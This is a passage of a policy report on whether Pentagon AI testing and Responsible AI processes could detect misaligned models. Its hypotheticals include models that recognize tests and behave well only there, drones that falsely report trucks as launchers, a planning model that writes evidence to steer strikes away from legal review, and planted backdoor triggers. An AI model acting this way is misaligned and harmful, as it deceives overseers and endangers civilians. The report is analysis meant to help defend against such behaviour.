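| Clean trials | Chance that this model achieves them | Failure rates ruled out if trials resemble use | Failure rates ruled out if the model recognizes 99% of tests |
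|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | Above about 10% | None |
| 300 | 74% | Above about 1% | Above about 99% |
| 2,995 | 5% | Above 0.1% | Above about 10% |

The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. The trials in this example are still independent, because the outcome of one has no effect on the next, but they no longer resemble real use, because the model is less likely to fail in a trial than on a mission. Testers who knew that the model recognizes 99 percent of tests could correct for this by running a hundred times as many trials, about 300,000 for the original claim. But they won't know that figure, and a model that recognizes tests that often is unlikely to tell them.

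The trials might also not be independent. Suppose the model can recognize a test from something all the trials share, such as the range's coordinates. Then it would recognize either every trial as a test or none of them, and it would have a 99 percent chance of a clean record whether the team ran 300 trials or 300,000.

If recognition varies from trial to trial, though, the long test of 2,995 trials has about a 95 percent chance of catching this model at least once, and will catch it three times on average. But a sound model that makes an accidental mistake once in 1,000 missions would also fail about three times in 2,995 trials. Testers who look only at the count will treat the two models alike and underestimate the danger of the misaligned one by a factor of a hundred.

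The details of those three failures might be more useful than the rest of the record combined. If the drone made an honest mistake, the truck should have looked like a launcher before the strike. If the drone had a clear view of the truck and reported a launcher anyway, somebody should ask why. Testers already have to document unexpected behavior, so the records would exist. The manual doesn't require them to stop a test with good statistical results to investigate three odd missions, but a good test director would.

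### The case for realistic trials and monitoring

Military testers have a good reply to this arithmetic. They can fail a drone for hitting trucks without knowing why it does so. If the model can tell a trial from a mission, they can make the trial more like a mission by using ordinary troops, a real chain of command, and an opposing force that is free to do what it likes. Any problem the trials miss should show up in the field, where every use is in effect another trial under real conditions.

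Parts of this are already policy. DoD encourages testers to use data from large military exercises, which are much harder to distinguish from operations than a scripted run on a range. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would have DOT&E ensure that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. The AI manual has test organizations support monitoring after a system is fielded, including automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. Program managers are also supposed to set triggers for new testing, which can include the passage of time.

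Testing against an adaptive opponent would expose the flaw in the truck-hunting drones. Once the opposing force noticed that parked trucks drew fire, it would park trucks everywhere, and the drones would waste their missiles in front of observers. Scripted trials might never include that situation, because their designers would be thinking about launchers. Adaptive testing works even if nobody on either side has heard of misalignment.

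Monitoring can also catch misconduct quickly. A model that misbehaves in 10 percent of real uses has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in its first 29. If the misconduct is obvious, such as one drone in ten ignoring an order to return, the unit will know within days. Monitoring is therefore enough for misconduct that is frequent and visible, and a commander does not need an alignment audit to ground those drones.

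The drones' false reports get past the analysts and are recorded as successes, however often they occur. A monitoring system that counts confirmed kills would show the drones performing very well. DoD might notice only when the tally of destroyed launchers exceeded the number the enemy owned, or when launchers recorded as destroyed kept firing.

According to the National Academies, some developers of autonomous vehicles selectively record the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree, and use them to improve the model. DoD could similarly log every case in which an operator overrides a model. Such a log would help where the operator can see what is going on. It would have missed the case in which a model moved an aim point to an empty warehouse, because the staff officer agreed with the change.

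Comparing models with each other looks more promising for cases like his. The Department of Defense lists differential testing, in which testers run similar systems on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. If one laboratory's model puts the battery at the warehouse and another's puts it beside the school, a person should look at the reports. No one needs to know the right answer beforehand, so the technique can be used during real operations, when the model has no test to recognize. It fails when both models have learned the same bad habit, which could well happen because competing laboratories use similar training methods and reward similar behavior.

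#### Rare triggers

An enemy who poisons training data can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when triggered by something such as an unusual phrase or a mark painted on a vehicle. The National Academies' committee concluded that even state-of-the-art test technology may be unable to detect some backdoor attacks before they are triggered, so it recommended red-teaming and performance monitors on fielded systems.

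If the trigger appears once in 100,000 uses and the model misbehaves every time it does, a test of 2,995 trials has about a 3 percent chance of including it, assuming the testers' conditions could produce it at all. Techniques on the manual's list, such as fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, are good at finding inputs that crash software but are very unlikely to produce a specific sentence by chance.

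A rare trigger has far more opportunities to appear in field use than in testing. At the Iran campaign's first-day pace of about 1,000 targets, a one-in-100,000 trigger would come up about every 100 days. Monitoring would have a decent chance of catching it eventually, if someone recognized it as more than one bad target among 100,000. The 30-day rule on adopting new frontier models interrupts this process, because a long clean record applies only to the version that produced it. The National Academies' committee expected that later versions of a fielded model would usually need shorter tests than earlier ones. That makes sense for small corrections, but a new frontier model often comes from a new training run, so the old record may be weak evidence about it.

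A trigger might also be something that no exercise can supply, such as good evidence that a real war has started. A model could behave well until it had that evidence, and a test would have to be remarkably convincing to provide it. This could happen without any scheming if the model treated the stakes as a reason to act differently, and nobody would have seen how it behaves when the stakes are that high.

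#### Failures that cannot be undone

Monitoring detects a failure after it happens so that the next one can be prevented. That is acceptable when the failure is a garbled summary or a lost drone, but not when the first failure is a strike on a school or a nuclear-armed state's early-warning radar, because reverting to an earlier version of the model cannot undo the harm.

The DOT&E official told the National Academies' committee that a primary objective was to make sure "intolerable outcomes" never occur, and that someone has to define them separately for each system. For such outcomes, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean trials that closely resemble real use. In practice, nobody can show this by counting trials. Engineers in other fields reach such low rates by understanding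 how the system works and adding independent safeguards, such as a second lock that doesn't depend on the first. Engineers mostly lack that understanding of frontier models, but a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model still helps, as does a rule that keeps the model away from decisions that could lead to intolerable outcomes.

The problem is worse when many systems run the same model. When a cracked seal makes one missile fail, the unit can inspect the others. Five hundred drones running one model share all its dispositions, so a trigger that reaches them all at once can make them fail together, before the unit can learn from a first failure.

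The committee agreed with DOT&E that before DoD fields a substantive update to an AI system on which lives or missions depend, it should run a smaller operational test of the update, possibly in a digital replica of the system. That test would catch an update that made the drones plainly worse. It would do little to detect the dispositions described here, for the same reasons that the original test did little to detect them.

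### Who is left to run the tests

Reading through strange missions instead of just counting them takes people with time and expertise, and DOT&E now has fewer of them. In 2023 the National Academies' committee judged that the office had neither the resources nor the expertise to put its ideas for AI testing into practice across DoD. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, Military Times, 2025). According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its staff's expertise. Because the office was already short of AI specialists, losing the contractors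 may matter as much as losing the staff.

Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Some military leaders also saw the office as too risk-averse, too late to get involved and too slow to report, according to the trade-press article *Test subject*. In the same article, Douglas Schmidt, who approved the AI test manual as DOT&E's director, argues for an independent office, saying, "You don't want the students to grade their own papers." Former senior defense officials made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, though they allowed that the cuts could speed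 up fielding.

In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing and independent evaluations. But the GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. The cuts were large among the action officers, who assess individual weapons. At the staffing level in Hegseth's order, 46 people cover 173 programs, or nearly four each even if the director takes a share.

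The office may lose money as well as people. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter on the GAO review, published in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), cites an earlier news report of an 80 percent cut in 2025. The two figures come from different years and may start from different baselines, so multiplying them would be a mistake.

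Congress has objected more than it has acted. In a public letter in June 2025, Warren urged Hegseth to reverse the decision (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). That October she and Representative Donald Norcross called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee required the GAO review, which produced a briefing in May 2026 and a public letter on June 30. None of this restores any staff positions. The Senate Appropriations Committee has since recommended about $1.07 trillion for the defense spending bill as a whole (*Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*), but that total doesn't settle what a small office will get. The Senate's draft policy bill would also give the office more work, since trials against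 adaptive opponents are among the most labor-intensive kinds of testing.

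## Responsible AI and the assurance tools of the Chief Digital and AI Office

DoD also has ethical principles for AI, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes tools for applying them. The principles apply more widely than Directive 3000.09 because they cover both combat and non-combat uses. They apply even to a model that summarizes reports or suggests targets to a person, which never goes to senior review under the directive. One principle concerns "unintended behavior", which is close to misalignment. However, the tools are voluntary, and the office designed its test software for image-recognition models.

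### The five principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in a memorandum in February 2020. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* lists them in full, and in shortened form they are:

- **Responsible.** DoD personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable.** DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people developed it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
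- **Reliable.** Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists.
- **Governable.** DoD designs AI to fulfill its intended functions and to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". DoD must also be able to switch off "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The governable principle covers misalignment because it applies whatever the cause of the behavior. Nobody at DoD intended the planning model to move an aim point to an empty warehouse, so DoD should be able to switch the model off. But the words "deployed" and "demonstrate" limit this part of the principle to models that are already in use and have visibly misbehaved. It doesn't help an official who suspects a model of a bad disposition before anyone has used it.

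The other half, about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, is a design requirement, so it applies earlier. An official could reasonably refuse a model because its supplier can't show that it has this ability, without proving that the model's goals are bad. Much depends on what evidence counts as showing it. The principle's wording assigns the ability to the AI itself, and the office reads it that way. For a project that detects and tracks objects, CDAO recommends tools for "competence estimation". Some estimate how uncertain the model is, and others flag images unlike those in its training data. The office says this addresses only part of the clause.

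These tools work well for unintended errors. A drone that can't make out the shape under a camouflage net could refer the decision to its operator instead of firing. The truck-hunting drones in the earlier example had correctly identified the truck, so an uncertainty estimate would have shown high confidence, and the pictures might have been ordinary. To catch them, DoD would need a safeguard outside the model, which the principle allows but the office's example leaves out.

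The traceable and reliable principles also matter for misalignment. The traceable principle gives DoD a reason to ask for a model's training data and the records of how the laboratory trained it, which an investigator looking for hidden goals would want. But the principle requires only "appropriate" understanding, so officials who can't get the records may decide that they don't need them. The reliable principle fits frontier models badly because it calls for well-defined uses, and these models are sold for a wide range of uses. If testers check an office assistant only on summaries, they won't learn how it plans strikes. Commanders who took the principle seriously would keep the assistant away from strike plans until somebody had tested it on them, which would limit the harm even if its dispositions remained unknown.

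### The Responsible AI Toolkit

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and in 2022 DoD turned the tenets into a plan with 64 lines of effort, each assigned to a part of the department. DoD named the approach Responsible AI, a term that its January 2026 strategy tied to models free of usage restrictions. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls the toolkit, released in November 2023, "the cornerstone" of the plan. The office called that version a minimum viable product, a first usable release that it would keep improving.

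A project team uses the toolkit as a long questionnaire. Each member filters the questions by role, such as program manager or tester, and sees who is responsible for each item and who only needs to know about it. The questions follow a sequence that the office calls SHIELD:

1. Set foundations: identify the laws, policies and possible harms that matter.
2. Hone operationalizations: turn them into things the team can measure.
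3. Improve and innovate: reduce the risks.
4. Evaluate: measure the results.
5. Log for traceability: keep the records in order.
6. Detect: monitor the system once people are using it.

Along the way, the team writes Statements of Concern, notes of a sentence or two that each describe a risk or opportunity, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. It tracks these statements for the life of the project. To address them, it can draw on a list of more than 70 tools, mostly open-source software, which the office offers as examples but does not endorse. At the end, the team has a set of answers it can export as a file and documents it can show to lawyers, security officials or senior reviewers.

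The office says any AI project can use the toolkit, but the typical project it describes has its own data engineers and model developers. Many of the questions are about how the team collected and labeled its data, and a team that licenses a language model from a commercial laboratory may be unable to answer them. CDAO announced that a later version for generative AI keeps much of the content and adds 33 tools.

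The toolkit marks some items as gates, which a team should address before it moves to the next stage. A shorter edition consists mostly of these items. The gates may not stop a project, because the team applies them to itself and may need to set the thresholds too. CDAO states that the toolkit is "a voluntary document and process" with no legal or policy authority of its own, so a program manager can skip it without breaking any rule.

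Since then the office has put more emphasis on speed. In slides from September 2025, Johnson (2025), the department's chief of Responsible AI, presented a rapid-deployment toolkit that shows only the most essential questions. The slogan on his closing slide is "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". A short list makes sense if busy teams would otherwise ignore a long one, but it tends to leave out unusual concerns such as a model's goals.

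### Scoring a risk with the Defense AI Guide on Risk

The toolkit includes the risk-scoring method from the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR). Assessors first agree on what counts as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence. They then give each risk one of those labels and one of four probability bands: very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (81 and above). A matrix converts the pair into a score. In the guide's example, a likely event with an extreme consequence scores 12, and the score drops to 4 if the team can make the event very unlikely.

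The assessors sort the risks into six categories (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability) and add up the scores in each. The people in charge decide what totals they will accept. One possible rule suggested in the guide is that every risk should score below 6, there should be no risk of harm to people or the environment, and each category should total less than 30. If a project misses its thresholds, the decision on fielding "should be escalated appropriately".

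Suppose a team is about to field the planning model and someone suggests that it may have learned to write plans that get approved instead of plans that are right. The consequence is extreme. Nobody has seen the model do this, so an assessor would be inclined to call it very unlikely, which gives the risk a score of 4 and passes the first part of the rule. But the lowest band runs from zero to about 20 percent, so a one-in-five chance of misalignment gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. If the assessor put the chance at 25 percent, the risk would fail with a score of presumably 8, since the guide's figures look like products of two numbers from one to four. The result depends on a probability that DoD has no established way to estimate.

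Because the second part of the suggested rule allows no risk of harm to people, it would catch the planning model. It would also catch nearly everything else an army uses, so few commanders are likely to adopt it.

The guide also ranks sources of risk in a ladder, with data at the bottom, followed by infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and, at the top, the operation of the model. It advises teams to start at the bottom, because they can't expect the system to operate as intended until they have dealt with the lower rungs. DoD usually can't inspect a commercial laboratory's training data, so the guide's reasoning, taken literally, would justify distrusting every commercial frontier model, though the office surely didn't intend that.

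Assessors also adjust scores when one AI tool depends on another. If a targeting tool feeds a drone, they estimate the strength of the link as a percentage, multiply the targeting tool's scores by it, and add the result to the drone's scores. For example, a category total of 7 with a link of 30 percent adds 2.1. This calculation leaves out two tools that run on the same laboratory's model but never exchange data, because neither depends on the other, even though they would have the same dispositions. An assessor could solve this by scoring the model itself as a capability on which both tools depend, and a high score for the model would then raise the score of every tool built on it.

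CDAO notes that the guide's questions are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria". They also don't amount to an authorization to operate, the formal acceptance of security risk that lets a system run on defense networks.

### Test frameworks and shared test software

In May 2024, the office published four frameworks to help testers write test strategies for AI-enabled systems in general. The frameworks do not produce a score or verdict. According to CDAO (2024), the first covers the model by itself, including the quality of its data, its biases, its resilience and whether its performance drifts over time. The second covers the people who use the system, the third how the AI works with the equipment around it, and the fourth the system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability in realistic operations. DoD's developmental testers have also adopted the frameworks, and DoD's guidebook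 *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) has a section on them.

The framework on users might be the most relevant to misalignment, even though the ones on data and algorithms sound closer to the subject. One of its topics is how far users trust the AI. The staff officer approved the planning model's warehouse plan because the officer believed the evidence. A test team could mix its own flawed plans in with the model's and count how many the officers approve. This wouldn't show whether the model has bad goals, but it would show how much harm a model with bad goals could do before its reviewers stopped it. The team can run this test without access to the model's training data, and the test works even if the model behaves well throughout.

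The office's shared software is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). In November 2022 the office asked companies to build prototypes. Its call, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, describes a suite of interoperable tools for testing AI models. The call covered only computer vision, specifically image classification and object detection. *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) lists natural language processing among the program's "out-of-scope testing issues", but the sentence is confusing because it also makes addressing such issues part of the program's goal.

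JATIC users run an image model through the tools to measure its performance. The contractor Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes two of the tools. One shows visually which parts of an image most affected the model's answer. The other alters images in ways that a particular sensor might, to test how well the model performs on them. The scope had not widened by February 2024. The slides in the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) state that JATIC is "focused entirely on AI Model Testing" and starts with image classification and object detection. The office said it chose this focus because model-testing tools are useful on many missions, while later stages of testing need specialist knowledge of each mission. It also wanted to address problems including DoD testers' lack of experience with AI and the shortage of tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions.

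JATIC could help explain a suspicious result, although it was never meant to examine a language model's goals. If its tools show that the drones' vision model almost never confuses a truck with a launcher in clear weather, a drone that reports a truck as a launcher in those conditions probably didn't do so because of a vision error. Good scores on vision tests, which are usually a reason to trust a system, would in this case strengthen the case for investigating it.

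### A commercial planning model goes through the questions

Suppose a command wants to field the planning model, which it licenses from a commercial laboratory, and a conscientious team takes the model through the toolkit. The items below are the ones that could bring up the model's goals or dispositions. They come from the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* and the matching questions on use in its *RAI Toolkit*.

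| Stage | Item | What it could bring out | Could an answer stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Risks, including possible emergent behaviors | A learned preference for plans that get approved | No, the team scores it and plans a response |
| Ideation | Use for purposes other than the original one | An assistant bought for summaries drafts strike plans | No, the team proposes mitigations |
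| Ideation | When automated decisions need human approval | The model may be good at getting approval | No |
| Ideation | Plans for overseeing the vendor | Whether the laboratory will share its own findings about the model | Only if the contract lets DoD walk away |
| Assessment | Anticipated failures and how to detect them | Misalignment, if somebody anticipates it | No |
| Assessment | Hidden qualities that are hard to measure | The model's goals | No, the team may revise its risk estimates |
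| Assessment | Flaws in human feedback used for later fine-tuning | Reviewers who reward convenient plans | Only if the team decides the data aren't good enough |
| Assessment | Whether AI suits the task | A possible bad disposition, weighed against the benefits | Yes, if the team itself answers no |
| Testing | Poisoned data, attacks, misuse and red-teaming | A planted trigger | Only through the security approval |
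| Testing and deployment | Whether the team has the required security approvals | Security weaknesses more than goals | Yes, but the power belongs to the security officials |
| Deployment | Incident reports, root-cause analysis and protection for whistleblowers | A pattern of odd plans | No, these apply once something has gone wrong |
| Use | Detecting unintended consequences, and rolling back or deactivating the system | Visible misbehavior | It can end use, if someone notices |
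| Use | Conditions for automatic retirement | Any finding that the team chose in advance | It can end use, if the team wrote the condition |

The question on human feedback comes closest to the cause of the warehouse plan. The model learned its habit because reviewers rewarded plans that looked good to them, and the question requires the team to consider whether human biases could affect such feedback. But CDAO's question is about feedback that updates or fine-tunes the model "at later stages", while this model learned its habits at the laboratory before the command licensed it. A thorough team would also put the question to the laboratory, though it might not get an answer.

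The testing stage is poorly suited to detecting misalignment. The team records how it has tested the system for performance, safety, maintainability, suitability, security and whether people can understand its outputs, and how the system stands up to attack and misuse. These results are useful, but the planning model could do well on every item even if it were misaligned. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, could go further, but CDAO recommends it for finding vulnerabilities. A red team with those instructions would probably try to trick the model into giving bad plans, and would be less likely to check whether it gives bad plans without being tricked.

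The suitability question gives the team the most room to act on concerns about misalignment. The team must judge whether the advantages of using AI outweigh the disadvantages, "known or possible". Because possible disadvantages count, a team that couldn't rule out a dangerous disposition would have good grounds to answer no. But the team answering the question is usually the one that wants the system, and it often has a schedule to meet. The toolkit doesn't require anyone else to check a yes answer.

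#### A concern that somebody does raise

The toolkit is more useful once a team member has thought of the danger and could write a Statement of Concern such as "The model may choose aim points that avoid legal review." The team then has to estimate the danger's impact and likelihood, propose a way to reduce it, and choose a way to measure progress, with benchmarks for success and failure.

To check whether a model steers plans away from legal review, a test team could use differential testing, having a second laboratory's model draft the same plans and counting how often the two models disagree about where a target is. Disagreements should be about as common near schools and hospitals as elsewhere, after adjusting for how hard each target is to locate. If they are much more common near schools, one of the models may be steering plans away from legal review, or may be worse at locating targets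 in crowded places.

The team has to think of the comparison itself, because the questions about emergent behavior and anticipated failures don't suggest it. The questions do give the team a place to record it, and someone has to keep track of it. If the comparison finds a problem, the team can take the result to people who can refuse the system. Security officials decide on the authorization to operate, although a model can be secure against hackers and still have bad goals. Lawyers can object to an unlawful use. For an autonomous weapon, the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 must check that the program has plans to follow the ethical principles. The governable principle has real force in this review, because the reviewers could reject a weapon whose builders can't explain how it will detect and avoid unintended consequences.

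The planning model is not a weapon, so it never reaches those reviewers. A Statement of Concern about it would go to the program manager, who could accept the risk.

### What the auditors found in October 2026

GAO published a review of Responsible AI on October 14, 2026, in response to a provision in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill. GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 AI projects and interviewed officials at the CDAO and elsewhere in DoD. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. GAO selected the projects, which made up fewer than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI that DoD had reported as of February 2026. The results show that certain problems exist but not how common they are.

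Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to apply the six tenets, and six of the ten had identified risks in using their projects in operations. But four said that their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. The answers about monitoring are more worrying for misalignment, because the governable principle relies on someone noticing that a system is misbehaving and switching it off.

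Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". She said people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that they weren't rules. It is therefore hard to see on what basis anyone could stop a project just for ignoring them.

The rest of the findings are counts rather than survey answers, so the small sample doesn't affect them. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which runs the toolkit and helps the rest of the department apply the principles, had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. Twenty-nine of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The division's working council, where different parts of DoD discuss problems with Responsible AI, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Military Times reports that officials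 blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. After the meetings resumed, the council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it should meet.

The plan leaves the checking of the 378 uses of AI to the services and agencies. The three people, who could not check that many, are there to give expert help to teams that lack it. Officials in the survey said that more access to such expertise would help them. The team with the planning model would need it, because few program offices have anyone who knows how a model might learn to produce output that pleases its reviewers.

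GAO didn't test any models, so its review doesn't show whether the toolkit works when people use it properly. A project team could follow all six tenets and still field the planning model.

### The department's response

DoD agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill vacancies while the office restructured after its move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD hadn't carried out either recommendation as of October 22, though eight days is too short a time to read much into that. An older recommendation, that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying DoD's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025, and GAO notes that DoD had only partly agreed with it. GAO also suggested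 that Congress consider ordering DoD to act on earlier recommendations, including that one and another on which organizations do what, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

The department's leadership may not want the careful process that the toolkit describes. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Secretary Hegseth complained about committees that take months or years, and argued that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" could mean models that don't quite do what their users want, or offices that haven't agreed with each other. Under either reading, the speech makes it harder for a program manager to delay a system over a Statement of Concern. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that they were increasingly worried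 about agencies putting fast adoption ahead of effective governance.

Neither recommendation would make the toolkit compulsory, but both could still help with misaligned models. A council that met regularly could informally pass doubts about a model between offices, which Directive 3000.09 has no procedure for doing. If the team with the planning model found that its disagreements clustered around schools, it could sensibly use the council to tell every other command that had licensed the same model.

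## Task Force Lima and the testing of generative AI

Neither DoD's manual on testing AI nor the CDAO's shared test software covers language models. The department's main attempt to address this was Task Force Lima, a group inside the CDAO that studied generative AI from August 2023 to December 2024. When the task force closed, the CDAO acknowledged that techniques for testing these models were limited. Thirteen months later, DoD's new AI strategy set the 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models.

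### What the task force did

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created the task force on August 10, 2023, in a memorandum titled *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). She directed it to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research efforts, evaluate solutions across everything from doctrine to facilities, teach people to use the technology responsibly, and coordinate with other agencies, allies, universities and industry.

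The task force could give guidance and make recommendations to the bodies that set policy, but it could not approve or refuse a model. Hicks listed five Pentagon offices with key roles, responsible for policy, research, purchasing, intelligence and information technology. DOT&E was not among them, though the list was open-ended.

Much of the task force's work was looking for uses for generative AI. At OUSD(A&S), the Pentagon's acquisition office, a team of data analysts was assigned to find ways language models might support the office's priorities. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told reporters that the task force analyzed hundreds of workflows over 12 months and sorted them into 15 areas (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*). Eight are warfighting areas, such as operational planning, intelligence and autonomous systems, and seven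 are administrative, such as finance, health records and legal analysis.

Sorting by job helps DoD match tools to offices, but it doesn't show when one model does several of the jobs. Operational planning and legal analysis are both on the list, and a command could use the same laboratory's model to draft strike plans and to check them for legal problems. If that model had learned to steer plans away from legal review, as in the warehouse example, a copy with the same disposition would be doing part of the review.

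#### What DoD published and what it kept

On December 11, 2024, Plumb announced that the task force had submitted a detailed report and that DoD was releasing the executive summary, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. Hicks's memorandum is also public, but without the attached charter and governance plan. The memorandum's footer reads "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments", which suggests that at least one attachment was classified or otherwise restricted.

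CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) is three pages long and contains no error rates, test results or names of commercial models, so outsiders have the task force's conclusions without most of the evidence. Any findings about how particular models behaved are in the unpublished report.

The task force's published conclusions mostly favor going ahead. It found widespread opportunities and recommended that DoD keep piloting generative AI rapidly, rely on commercial models, and make sure it could license frontier models for its own networks. But it also wanted test teams embedded in the pilots, and it warned leaders to deploy generative AI only where it is well suited. It said users should understand a model's limitations before deploying it in applications critical to safety or security.

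The task force recommended its own closure and proposed eight follow-up efforts, all led by the CDAO. One is to monitor and adopt new techniques for testing generative AI, in coordination with DOT&E. Five months later, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E.

The task force's lessons were also supposed to go to the Responsible AI Working Council so that every part of DoD could use them. But the long gap in the council's meetings began just as the task force was finishing, so an office that wanted to know what the pilots had revealed about a particular model would have had to ask other offices itself.

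### The risks in the guidance

DoD's public guidance and test work on generative AI deal with these risks:

- Invented facts, or hallucinations. The task force thought commercial developers were already beginning to reduce them.
- Data leaks. Staff might paste sensitive text into a commercial chatbot, so the task force wanted DoD to expand its own experimental platforms, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. It also worried about "classification by aggregation", in which facts that are harmless individually add up to a secret.
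- Security weaknesses, which the task force said were changing faster than DoD's process for authorizing networks. It didn't single out prompt attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, but they belong here.
- Outputs that nobody can explain.
- Bias. It isn't in the task force's public summary, but DoD had testers look for it in a medical pilot in 2024.

The public summary doesn't include deception by the model or a model that pursues goals of its own. Giving these risks lower priority was probably sensible in 2024 for chatbots that summarized documents, but omitting them affects which precautions people take. The usual precaution against invented facts is to teach users to check them. With the warehouse plan, that works only if the officer checks the battery's position against a source the model hasn't touched, because the model wrote up the evidence to match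 its plan.

DoD released the generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit on the same day it closed the task force. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit turns a departmental memorandum on governing generative AI into assessments that project leaders can carry out. The most useful addition for addressing misalignment may be a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for the job. A team could decide against using a language model to pick aim points because errors are so hard to check, without any evidence that the model has bad goals.

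#### Treating the output as unverified

Newer guidance takes an approach that suits misaligned models better, although it is about code. A DoD instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. This code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by a person, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Before deployment, each part of DoD must verify that an AI tool's performance benchmarks are good enough for the intended use, and then keep monitoring them.

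This rule applies equally whether a flaw in the code comes from a mistake, an attack or a model's own goals. The instruction also directs software teams to record which models and versions they used. If DoD learned in 2027 that a certain model had been inserting weaknesses into code, it could find the affected programs instead of rechecking everything.

The reviewer is the weak point, because a model that has learned to write whatever reviewers approve will write code that looks fine to them. Programmers can at least test the code by running and attacking it, but nobody can test a strike plan this way before the strike. An equivalent rule for plans would have to require independent confirmation of the most important facts, such as the target's location.

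### What the test pilots could have caught

#### The Scale AI contract

In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI for one year to build a framework for testing language models. The company told DefenseScoop (2024) that it would measure model performance, offer real-time feedback for troops, and create test sets for military support work, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, which record what went right and wrong in an operation. C4ISRNET (2024) describes the product as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. Scale AI also planned to combine benchmark scores with qualitative feedback, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Scale AI to Create LLM Test, Evaluation Use Cases for CDAO*.

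Neither DoD nor Scale AI appears to have published any results, so the best available approach is to consider what such a test could find. Suppose a model has learned that commanders like summaries that leave out their mistakes. The testers give it 200 after-action reports to summarize, 20 of which describe a mistake by the commander who will read the summary. A sound model omits the main finding in 5 percent of all reports. The misaligned model also omits it in 5 percent of the 180 ordinary reports, but in 60 percent of the 20 that describe the commander's mistake.

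| | Ordinary reports (180) | Embarrassing reports (20) | All reports (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 9 omissions | 1 omission | 10 omissions (5%) |
| Misaligned model | 9 omissions | 12 omissions | 21 omissions (10.5%) |

A tester who looks only at the total might conclude that the model is somewhat prone to missing findings and still pass it. Comparing the two kinds of report would reveal the problem at once, but only if the test set includes embarrassing reports, the answer key includes the embarrassing findings, and the model behaves in the test as it would with a real commander.

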